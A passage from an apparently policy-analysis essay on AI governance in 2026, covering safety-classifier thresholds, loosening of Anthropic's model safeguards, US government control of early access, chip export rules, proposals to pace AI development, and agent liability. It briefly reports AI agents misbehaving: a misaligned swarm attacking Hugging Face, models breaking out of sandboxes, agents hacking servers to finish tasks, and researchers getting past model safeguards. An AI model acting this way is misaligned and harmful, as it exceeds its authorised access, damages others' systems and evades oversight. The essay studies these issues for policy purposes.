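| 20 | 99 | 1 | 2,500 |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 50 stops 15 more requests from attackers and blocks 500 more legitimate ones, or about 33 for each attacker's request stopped. Lowering it again to 20 stops only four more and blocks another 1,900, or 475 for each. Whether the second change is worthwhile depends on how much harm one missed request could do, so it would be absurd if the risk were spam but might be sensible if it were a pathogen.

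At the strictest setting, fewer than 4 per cent of blocked requests are misuse, so a single block is very weak evidence against a customer. A provider that wants to close accounts needs to look at a longer record.

Fable 5's safeguards became stricter at first and were loosened later. Amazon researchers reported a way to make the model identify software flaws it should have declined to look for, and the US government responded on 12 June with an export order that led Anthropic to suspend both models for everyone. Before Fable 5 returned on 1 July, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic itself said the change added little safety, because several weaker models could find the same flaws.

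### Loosening the safeguards

A provider can reduce mistaken blocks by accepting more missed misuse or by building a better classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) describes the second approach. The company rewrote the rules that define which biology questions are dangerous, spelled out harmless uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. Biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 per cent in its tests. In the invented example, a similar improvement would cut the legitimate requests blocked at the middle setting from 600 to 90 while still missing only five cases of misuse.

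People could now ask about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology with far fewer interruptions. Fable 5 still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a fallback model, now the newer Opus 5. To show why such questions are hard to sort, Anthropic noted that makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and that the developers of captopril, a blood pressure drug, started from toxic components of snake venom.

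Each new version loosened the safeguards further. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reports that with Fable 5.1, in late summer, some users could expect roughly 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. It also reports an 85 per cent reduction for medicine and biology, which may be the August improvement again. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, including about 60 per cent fewer in cybersecurity and 40 per cent fewer in biology. If the biology reductions of August and November compound, Fable now blocks about nine biology requests for every 100 it blocked at launch.

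Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. Its August announcement does not give a figure for how much misuse the old and new classifiers missed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new classifier is better or just more lenient. The company also had a commercial reason to loosen the safeguards. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. A provider that blocks too much loses customers, but most of the harm from an attack it fails to block falls on other people. Outside testing of the blocking threshold would help correct that imbalance.

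Even so, Anthropic's five months of adjustments support the case for hosted models. The company tightened the safeguards once and relaxed them repeatedly, and each change reached everyone using the model. If it had published the weights on 9 June, every copy would have stayed the same unless its owner chose to change it.

### OpenAI's approach

OpenAI admitted more people to its specialised programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. Neowin contrasted the programme's thousands of developers with the select few companies that could use Mythos. Developers who verify themselves get more useful help with security work from OpenAI's ordinary models. OpenAI then added GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for security specialists, as a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. It therefore had at least three levels of access, for the general public, verified developers and the defenders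 of critical systems.

A larger programme helps more defenders, but it also gives the provider more people to check and more chances of admitting the wrong one. Anthropic also moved towards larger programmes later. When it published *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), it had recently expanded the Cyber Verification Program and the Life Sciences Verification Program, through which organisations now apply for access to Mythos.

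OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes classifiers that read the model's answer as it appears. In higher-risk cases, the system can pause the answer while a larger model reviews the conversation, and it withholds the answer only if that review goes against the user. A legitimate user who is wrongly flagged may therefore face only a delay. OpenAI can also review the whole account after flagged activity, which helps distinguish a persistent attacker from a security researcher who uses the same vocabulary.

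### The government's growing role

A government can stop people using a hosted model by persuading or compelling one company, but to stop them using a published model it has to find everyone who has a copy. Officials are therefore attracted to structured access for the same reason as providers, which is the control it offers. During 2026, the US government became involved in deciding who gets the newest models first.

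President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and may work with the government to choose those partners. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days of access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Under the order, none of this authorises a compulsory licence or approval for releasing a model.

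On paper, a developer can decline to take part. Mondaq's legal analysis, *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*, suggests that participation may be close to compulsory in practice, because a company that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

The first prominent case came within weeks, when OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June. At the government's request, it offered the models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The group had 20 members, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Stack. Park's *The Federal Gate* quotes a staff memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview. OpenAI accepted the arrangement as a short-term step towards wider release, but said in its announcement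 that it should not become the long-term default.

In July, CNBC's article *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter who said the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. One source said future releases to early partners would need explicit government approval. The decisions would run through Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws. A White House official denied that the government approves releases, saying that testing was voluntary and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies."

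Both accounts may be partly true. The executive order gives nobody the power to approve a release, as the official said. But OpenAI publicly confirmed that it limited GPT-5.6 because the government asked. It made that decision two weeks after an export order took Anthropic's models off the market, and a government request is hard to refuse so soon after such an order. The claim that every future partner would need approval is less certain because it came from anonymous sources.

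The administration finished its voluntary framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* that OpenAI began releasing its next model, GPT-6 Astra, in phases on 3 September.

At the end of September, Trump and technology executives signed a voluntary White House accord. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight: controls inside each company, an internal team that checks them, an independent auditor, and a board committee. The auditors could check whether a classifier works as intended, which would supply some of the evidence missing from Anthropic's announcements, but none of the four layers determines who may use a model early.

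### Objections and replies

Critics worry first that a company with the power to decide who may use a strong model can also hold back its competitors. Fable 5's classifiers flag attempts at distillation. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that they also flag requests about building cutting-edge AI. Anthropic argues that a rival could use distillation to produce a nearly equal model and release it without safeguards. That is a real danger, but blocking distillation also protects Anthropic's sales, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason influenced the decision.

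Government involvement shifts some of this power to officials but doesn't remove it. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use the choice of partners to punish companies in conflict with the administration. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic was already in such a conflict, having sued after the Defense Department labelled it a supply chain risk. John Coleman of the free-speech group FIRE objected to a few people controlling a powerful technology "without democratic transparency and accountability" (quoted in Combs, 2026, *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*).

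Shevlane anticipated the complaint about power and gave two replies. First, governments or independent bodies can set the rules that providers follow, just as governments forbid shops to sell alcohol to children. Second, publishing a model spreads power less evenly than people assume. It lets everyone use the model without giving them a say in how others use it, and some technologies mostly help those who are already powerful. Handcuffs are widely available, for example, but this has not given everyone the power to make arrests, and employees cannot use workplace surveillance software to monitor their boss.

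The second reply is persuasive for surveillance software but weaker for a model that finds software flaws, since a small company could use the model to protect itself. The first reply depends on how good the rules are. Anthropic has called for strong regulation that applies equally to all leading developers, with a durable and transparent process for government involvement, and an unpublished voluntary framework falls well short of that.

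Restricted access also leaves out many legitimate users, especially small organisations and those outside the United States. When Fable 5 came out, Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks told Help Net Security that a capability held by only 200 organisations "barely moves the needle for the industry." OpenAI similarly said that its own preview kept the best tools from defenders and from partners abroad. tbreak reported that when Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 came out, customers in the United Arab Emirates could buy Fable, but Mythos went only to a set of US organisations.

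In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute, a close ally's testing body, until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report relayed by the Greek outlet enikos.gr in *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. A US official said the administration wanted to secure American systems first. The institute did not receive Mythos 5.1, although it had tested GPT-6 Astra before release. Excluding one of the world's best-funded government testing bodies makes it harder to find faults in the safeguards. The exclusion seems to have ended, since the institute tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its November release.

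Supporters of tiered access reply that people can benefit from a model they cannot use. Mozilla has worked with successive Claude models to find bugs in its Firefox browser, and its engineer Brian Grinstead told Help Net Security that each round left fewer to find. That benefits Firefox users everywhere. Access also tends to widen with time. Business customers can now use Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's code-scanning product, Claude Security, without joining the verification programme. These arguments are strongest for widely used software with a well-staffed maintainer. They apply less to a hospital in Nairobi that runs its own old programs and has nobody on the partner list to check them.

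Business customers with access objected to the loss of privacy. Many had contracts under which Anthropic stored none of their data, and the 30-day retention rule overrode those terms. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* reports that Anthropic introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards after customers pushed back. The company says this system protects privacy as well as storing nothing would, while still letting Anthropic act against malicious use. If that is right, providers can monitor customers without keeping a month of their conversations.

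The criteria for admission remain the weakest part of the American arrangement. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes membership of the government's trusted-partner programme as one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America and reports confusion about who qualifies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large companies got a preview of the framework while open-source developers were mostly left out. A coalition from the left and right wants the White House to publish the framework.

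One reasonable argument for keeping the NSA's test questions secret is that developers could train their models to do well or badly on them. That argument does not apply to the conditions for becoming a partner. Shevlane proposed a central body that would host models from many developers and, with outside advice, decide consistently who may use which capabilities. Even without such a body, officials could publish the conditions, give reasons for refusals and allow appeals, so that a rejected hospital or software project would know what it had to change.

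## The case for limiting computing power and the pace of development

Tool limits and customer checks apply only after somebody has trained a capable model. People who favour limits on computing power want to act earlier. If a company cannot get enough chips, it cannot train the model, and nobody has to control the model's tools or vet its users. Some supporters want to hold back rival countries, which US export law already tries to do. Others want to slow down everyone, including the leading American companies, and so far they have mostly produced essays, bills and a draft treaty.

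### Why chips are easier to control than software

The standard account, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by nineteen researchers from academia, civil society and industry, argues that compute, the computing power used to train or run a model, is easier to govern than anything else that goes into AI. Large-scale training is hard to hide because it takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of electricity. Chips are physical, so a seller can withhold them, whereas anyone with a copy of a dataset, an algorithm or a trained model can pass it on. Officials can also count chips and add up their speed. A few companies dominate several key steps in making chips, and one of them, the Dutch company ASML, builds all the machines that print the finest circuits.

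A competent programmer could write the harness for Ana's travel app in an afternoon, but nobody can make an advanced chip at home.

AI progress also depends heavily on compute. The amount used to train leading systems grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years, doubling about every five and a half months, according to *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024). A developer whose compute stopped growing while its rivals' kept doubling would soon fall behind, unless it found ways to do much more with the same chips. Running models takes chips too, so a limit on compute also restricts how many copies of an agent a company can run at once. A swarm like the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face requires many machines.

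The nineteen researchers say that control over compute would let a government see who is developing advanced AI and influence which systems get built, when and by whom. Some of the same researchers, including Heim and Anderljung, warn in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that governing compute could create new risks for society. The main danger is the government's influence over what gets built. An office that allocates chips can decide who gets to build AI at all, and it could favour friends or shut out critics, just as officials choosing early users of a model could. Counting chips is also a crude way to measure danger, since a weather service and a company training a hacking agent may own the same hardware.

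### The American rule on rented chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. For several years, the rules seemed to let Chinese companies rent time on the best chips in data centres abroad, though they could not buy them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that demand for chips then fell in China and rose among its neighbours, until Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly ranked among the ten largest importers.

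According to BIS (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides, or will provide, certain companies with more than 12,000,000 units of computing power. These are companies with headquarters in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

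The unit is total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Multiplying by the bit length puts chips that do many rough calculations on the same scale as chips that do fewer precise ones. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can perform about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

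989.5 × 16 = 15,832 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

The limit allows at most 757 of these chips. When a chip's score varies with bit length, the highest score counts. The newer B300 has a TPP of about 54,000, based on 13,500 trillion four-bit operations a second, so 223 of them are enough to exceed the limit. The TPP figures below are estimates from National Law Review.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the limit |
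|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

Nvidia sells the B300 in racks of 72. Three racks come to 11,664,000 TPP, just within the limit, and four are well over it.

This is very little computing power for training a leading model. If 757 H100s ran at 40 per cent of their top speed, a reasonable rate for a long training run, they would perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. They would need more than ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which an earlier American rule began to control a model's weights. The limit is also low enough to affect many ordinary business customers. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), points out that the earlier rule let companies export more than twice as much without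 a licence.

### Owners, records and deadlines

BIS considers where a customer's ultimate parent company is based, not only the customer's own address. Suppose a data centre in Portugal rents 200 B200 chips to a start-up in Singapore whose ultimate parent is in Beijing, and another 150 to a retailer in Shanghai. Neither customer exceeds the limit alone, but the limit applies to the total the data centre provides to all such companies, and the combined 350 chips exceed it at 12,600,000 TPP. Dividing the chips between two buildings that share work over a network would not avoid the limit, because BIS counts linked data centres together.

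Before shipping chips to a data centre, the seller has to obtain records of how the data centre checks its own customers, including who owns or controls them. The seller needs these records to show that it had no "knowledge", which in export law includes being aware that something is highly probable. If the data centre refuses to provide them, the refusal counts as a warning sign, and BIS presumes that the seller knew unless it resolves the doubt before proceeding. Data centres therefore have a strong commercial reason to keep good records, because one that cannot produce them may have trouble buying chips.

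The duty continues after delivery. A data centre that starts renting chips above the limit to a Chinese company needs a licence for the change of use, even if it had no part in importing them. WilmerHale notes that American companies running data centres abroad get no exemption. The rule exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that suggests products on a shopping site, provided somebody reports the arrangement to BIS. The Shanghai retailer might qualify, but not if it also used the chips to generate advertisements.

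Data centres that were already serving such companies above the limit have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) quotes the rule's warning that those without one may "face future export restrictions". Because of worries about smuggling, sellers now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips are for, unless the recipient belongs to an American company and the seller files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with a narrower exception.

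Some of this may not survive a challenge in court. BIS used to advise that selling computing time was outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over such services, which Congress has not passed. BIS now says that part of the ban has existed since 2023, for any data centre where a restricted company uses more than half of the computing power, and it is asking companies that broke that part to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the claims about past conduct contestable. According to BIS's announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

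The rule also removed an earlier control on model weights. In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule introduced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of closed models, meaning those whose developers have not published them, if training had taken at least 10²⁶ operations. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explains that officials would have presumed approval for the United States and 18 allies or partners and refusal for everywhere else. BIS said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, so its formal removal changes little in practice. But American export policy now concentrates on the hardware and has dropped its one standing control designed for the finished file. (The June order that took Anthropic's models off the market suggests that officials still have other export powers over models.)

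The rule slows companies from certain countries, but not AI development as a whole. An American developer may install as many chips at home as it can buy and power, and a French or Indian one may rent as many as it can afford. According to National Law Review, even a Chinese company can rent chips in a data centre inside the United States without triggering the rule, because nobody has exported them. BIS presented the rule alongside a commitment to spread American technology around the world, which would speed up AI elsewhere.

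### From a pause to pacing

The best-known attempt to slow AI development came in March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. Bengio was among those who signed. The companies did not all stop training such systems, and governments did not impose a moratorium.

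In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, written in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), thinks that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little. He says that the value of a pause always depended on how people would use the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. Studying them to learn how to control later systems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. Amodei now believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, spent on alignment (making models pursue what their developers intend), could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

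This is a good argument about laboratory research but a weaker one about institutions. Training inspectors, agreeing on what to measure and drafting laws did not require a model that could hack. Legislation moves very slowly, as Amodei himself complains, and governments that had started in 2023 would have had three more years to do this work.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing course. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. It did little economic damage, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That is one executive's forecast, but The Indian Express' *Anthropic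 co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Sam Altman, chief executive of Anthropic's main competitor, OpenAI, agreeing "that we need to pace the frontier".

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean taking enough time over each model to make it safe, and having outsiders confirm this, without halting training or technical progress. The September plan has three parts. First, each leading company would give a team of outside evaluators the same access as its employees, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Some of these agreements would need government help, because the law makes it hard for competitors to coordinate. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, while keeping their export controls on chips.

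Anthropic immediately committed to the first part. It has since begun working with embedded evaluators, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026).

### A speed limit on AI research

The November essay proposes a law. Anthropic had already moved partly in this direction in June, when Amodei called for mandatory testing of models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he thought more aggressive regulation might become necessary later. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists the five elements of the new proposal. Companies would have to assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Embedded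 evaluators would become compulsory. Companies could not use a new model to help develop more advanced ones until 60 to 90 days had passed. They would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

The waiting period is the most original of these. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away. To take an invented example, suppose a company develops a new model in 120 days. That model helps build the next in 60 days, and each later model takes half as long as the one before. The company finishes five models in about 233 days, and by then a new generation arrives every few days. If each model has to wait 90 days before it can work on its successor, the four waits add 360 days, so the fifth model is finished after about 593 days. There can be only about four generations a year, however fast the research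 becomes.

| Waiting period | Time to the fifth model | Most generations possible in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 233 days | No limit |
| 14 days | 289 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 473 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 593 days | 4 |

The 14-day row shows Anthropic's current policy. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that when a newly trained model advances the frontier, the company bars its use in research on future models for two weeks, except for safety work. The proposed law would let a qualified agency extend the longer wait.

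A waiting period limits how often one model can help build the next, but not how large each step is. A company allowed four generations a year might make each one a bigger jump, and it could keep using its older models for research while it waits. The rule also requires separating research on future models from a company's other work. That is hard when, as at Anthropic, AI writes more than 80 per cent of the code that goes into the company's systems. Fixing an internal tool could count as ordinary maintenance or as help with the next model. The whole plan depends on whether embedded evaluators can make such judgements.

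Anthropic has also delayed its next model by moving pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. It did so to improve the model's security and alignment, and said no safety incident had caused the delay. According to Freedom Bunker, the company also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

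He also said that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. That lead is, in effect, the time available for a slow-down that China does not join. If every 90-day wait delayed American progress by its full length, two to four waits would use it up. The actual delay would probably be shorter, since work continues during a wait, but the lead is limited enough that Amodei pairs pacing with export controls. Preventing Chinese companies from renting chips gives American companies more time to be careful. Amodei rejects a complete halt, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of this competition. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believes that companies can build it safely.

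### Support and criticism

More than 1,300 employees of American frontier AI companies have signed an open letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, an analysis from the think tank Institute for Progress, Fist and Khan identify three claims in the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be seriously risky, and that having the option to slow down is a good way to reduce the risk. They consider all three uncertain and warn that slowing AI could delay new medicines and other large benefits. They recommend preparing now, through measures that would do little harm if the danger proves exaggerated. Building the ability to slow down is easier to defend than slowing down today, because it doesn't require certainty that companies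 are close to fully automating AI research.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of Amodei's principles but doubts that they would constrain companies much. The leading companies already test their models, and a company could write a risk assessment that met the wording of a law but revealed little. Mowshowitz also says that evaluators have not received the full employee-like access they were promised, because even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect. If that is right, the part of the plan meant to verify all the others is already weaker than it looked in September.

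From the opposite side, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but doesn't address how to align the officials who could shut it down. He adds that rules for frontier companies favour those that can afford many lawyers. His complaint about officials has some force, and it also applies to officials who choose a model's first users. Published criteria and a right of appeal would help in both cases. His complaint about lawyers is less convincing for companies like Argil, which the rules would cover only if they trained frontier models themselves, but it is fairer for a newcomer that wants to compete with Anthropic.

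### The White House Accord

The government's main response to the companies' warnings was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement of 29 September that set out four layers of controls and audits. President Trump signed it with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The text, quoted at length in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, calls for companies to monitor their models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and to make sure the models do not break into other systems.

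The executives had come to Washington after suggesting that AI development should slow down. But the layers of control do not limit computing power or the pace of development, so a company could comply fully and still train its next model twice as fast.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains that it creates no penalties, names no agency to supervise it and sets no technical standards for the auditors. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could still punish a firm that broke its promises, because the companies made them in public. The commission would more easily catch a company that lied about having an auditor than a company that hired a lenient auditor.

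The accord now has deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Outsiders will at least be able to see whether each company has named an auditor on time.

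According to the accord, it may make sense to turn the steps into law eventually. Politics have moved in that direction. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that Trump had earlier dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as "a hoax", and cites a poll in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who back stricter limits on AI.

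### Bans and a draft treaty

Some politicians think that pacing concedes too much. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, have proposed a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, which usually means AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. On the night Amodei published the November essay, Casar replied that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", Common Dreams reports. Amodei's plan would let a company continue if it passed every test, whereas a permanent ban would set a limit that applied regardless of test results. The bill has not passed, so it too is likely to lapse in early January.

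A ban on superintelligence has to take effect before anyone builds it, so officials need an early sign that a developer is getting close. Measuring the computing power used in training is one way to get that sign. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, took this approach in a draft international agreement in November 2025. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and supervise those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Governments would move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into facilities that inspectors could monitor. The agreement would also prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence, and would stay in force until people knew how to build it safely.

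The treaty's limits are far stricter than the American export rule. Sixteen H100s have a combined TPP of about 253,000, about 2 per cent of the amount that triggers the licence requirement. The 757 chips that a data centre may rent to a Chinese company without a licence could reach the treaty's training limit in about 39 days, running at the same 40 per cent of top speed. GPT-4, which the 2023 letter used as its ceiling, probably needed about twenty times as much training computation as the treaty would allow.

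The treaty would therefore end frontier AI development everywhere. Its drafters accept that this would be costly for industry and financial markets, but argue that a race to superintelligence would be worse. They disagree with Amodei largely over whether companies can learn to build such systems safely while continuing to make them stronger. Amodei thinks they can, and has promised to stop if he changes his mind. The institute does not think anyone should rely on a developer to judge that about its own work. No government has adopted the draft, and even a willing one would need a way to check that others were complying.

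## The case for open access, liability and better defences

Opponents of restrictions start from the fact that withholding a tool, an account or a chip only stops people who can't get it elsewhere. They would keep capable models widely available, hold whoever causes harm liable, and focus on protecting the hospitals, banks and websites that an AI agent might attack.

### Who bears the cost of a restriction

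Restrictions first burden the people who obey them. A hospital's security team has to apply for a verified account and wait for an answer, while a criminal can steal an account or download an open-weight model. Safety classifiers also obstruct legitimate users. Anthropic's stricter July classifier, for example, interrupted programmers doing ordinary debugging. Defenders are especially likely to be blocked because they ask the same questions about vulnerabilities that attackers do.

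Restrictions also favour large companies. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, complained at a hearing on 30 September that AI executives were calling for regulation while backing measures that would exempt them from competition law and let them help write the rules. Small developers would then have to follow rules that their largest competitors had helped write.

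Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, propose a different use of the effort. They consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think society will change only as fast as people and organisations do. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, while clinical trials still take years. The researchers disagree both with people who expect superintelligence to remove such obstacles and with people who treat existing institutions as fixed and want the technology to fit around them. Many AI executives hold the first view, and so do some of the industry's strongest critics, which is why those critics concentrate on slowing the technology down.

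The researchers "expect highly capable AI models to continue to be widely available", so they look for ways to reduce risk other than aligning models or limiting who has access to them. They want many kinds of defence and call resilience, roughly a society's ability to withstand a shock and adapt to it, the most neglected. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, had set out the view behind this, comparing AI to electricity and the internet.

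The argument depends heavily on the prediction about the availability of dangerous models. If governments could keep these models scarce for ten years, defenders could use that time to prepare, and Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can buy valuable time. Their own proposal also faces the problem that organisations change slowly. A hospital has to find the money for new software, test it and train its staff, whereas an attacker needs nobody's approval. Kapoor and colleagues do say that institutions need serious reform, but that would also be slow.

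### Open weights

More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have asked policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that such models strengthen defence and increase transparency, according to a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*.

A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can use it for defence without sending patient records or a list of its security weaknesses outside the building, and no provider can close its account in the middle of an attack. For a hospital in Nairobi that is on no developer's partner list, such a model may be the strongest one it can rely on. Open weights also help transparency, because outside researchers can examine them and repeat each other's tests without asking the developer, whereas the UK AI Security Institute had no access to Mythos 5.1.

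These companies have an interest in the outcome, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Google and Microsoft rent out machines. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has the opposite interest, since his company sells access to closed models. He thinks open models are more likely to do the reverse of what the letter promises. 葉 also reports that Mindgard, a British security company, got Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, to produce dangerous information about cyberattacks, assassinations and biological weapons. People sometimes get past the safeguards on hosted models too, but the provider can then fix those safeguards.

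The case for open weights is strongest for software, because the owner of a program can fix a flaw as soon as a model finds it. It is much weaker for biology, because a model that helps someone design a pathogen does not give everyone else a vaccine against it.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

If models stay available, the law can still punish what people do with them. The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), by the law firm Dickinson Wright, explains that anyone who loses at least $5,000 can sue. The requirement of intent is difficult to apply to AI agents, because an agent may break into a server as the quickest way to finish its task without the company running it knowing. One clause of the CFAA covers damage caused recklessly, and Mondaq's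 *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) suggests that it could apply to a company that switches off safeguards while leaving a system connected to the outside world. But that clause still requires that somebody intentionally accessed the computer.

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October to close this gap. The bill treats operators and developers differently.

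An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. The scope of this liability depends heavily on what the operator has to know. If knowing that the agent is running is enough, almost every operator meets the requirement. If the operator has to know that the agent is likely to break into something, which is how 葉 describes the test, a company can lower its risk of liability by not investigating what its agent might do. "Recklessly" is also an odd word for a program, since in law it usually describes a person who ignores a serious risk. Hawley's own summary more clearly applies the word to users, who would be liable for deploying agents recklessly.

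A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. It could not avoid liability by not testing its model, because "reason to know" covers what a sensible test would have revealed. Courts would have to decide which safeguards are reasonable.

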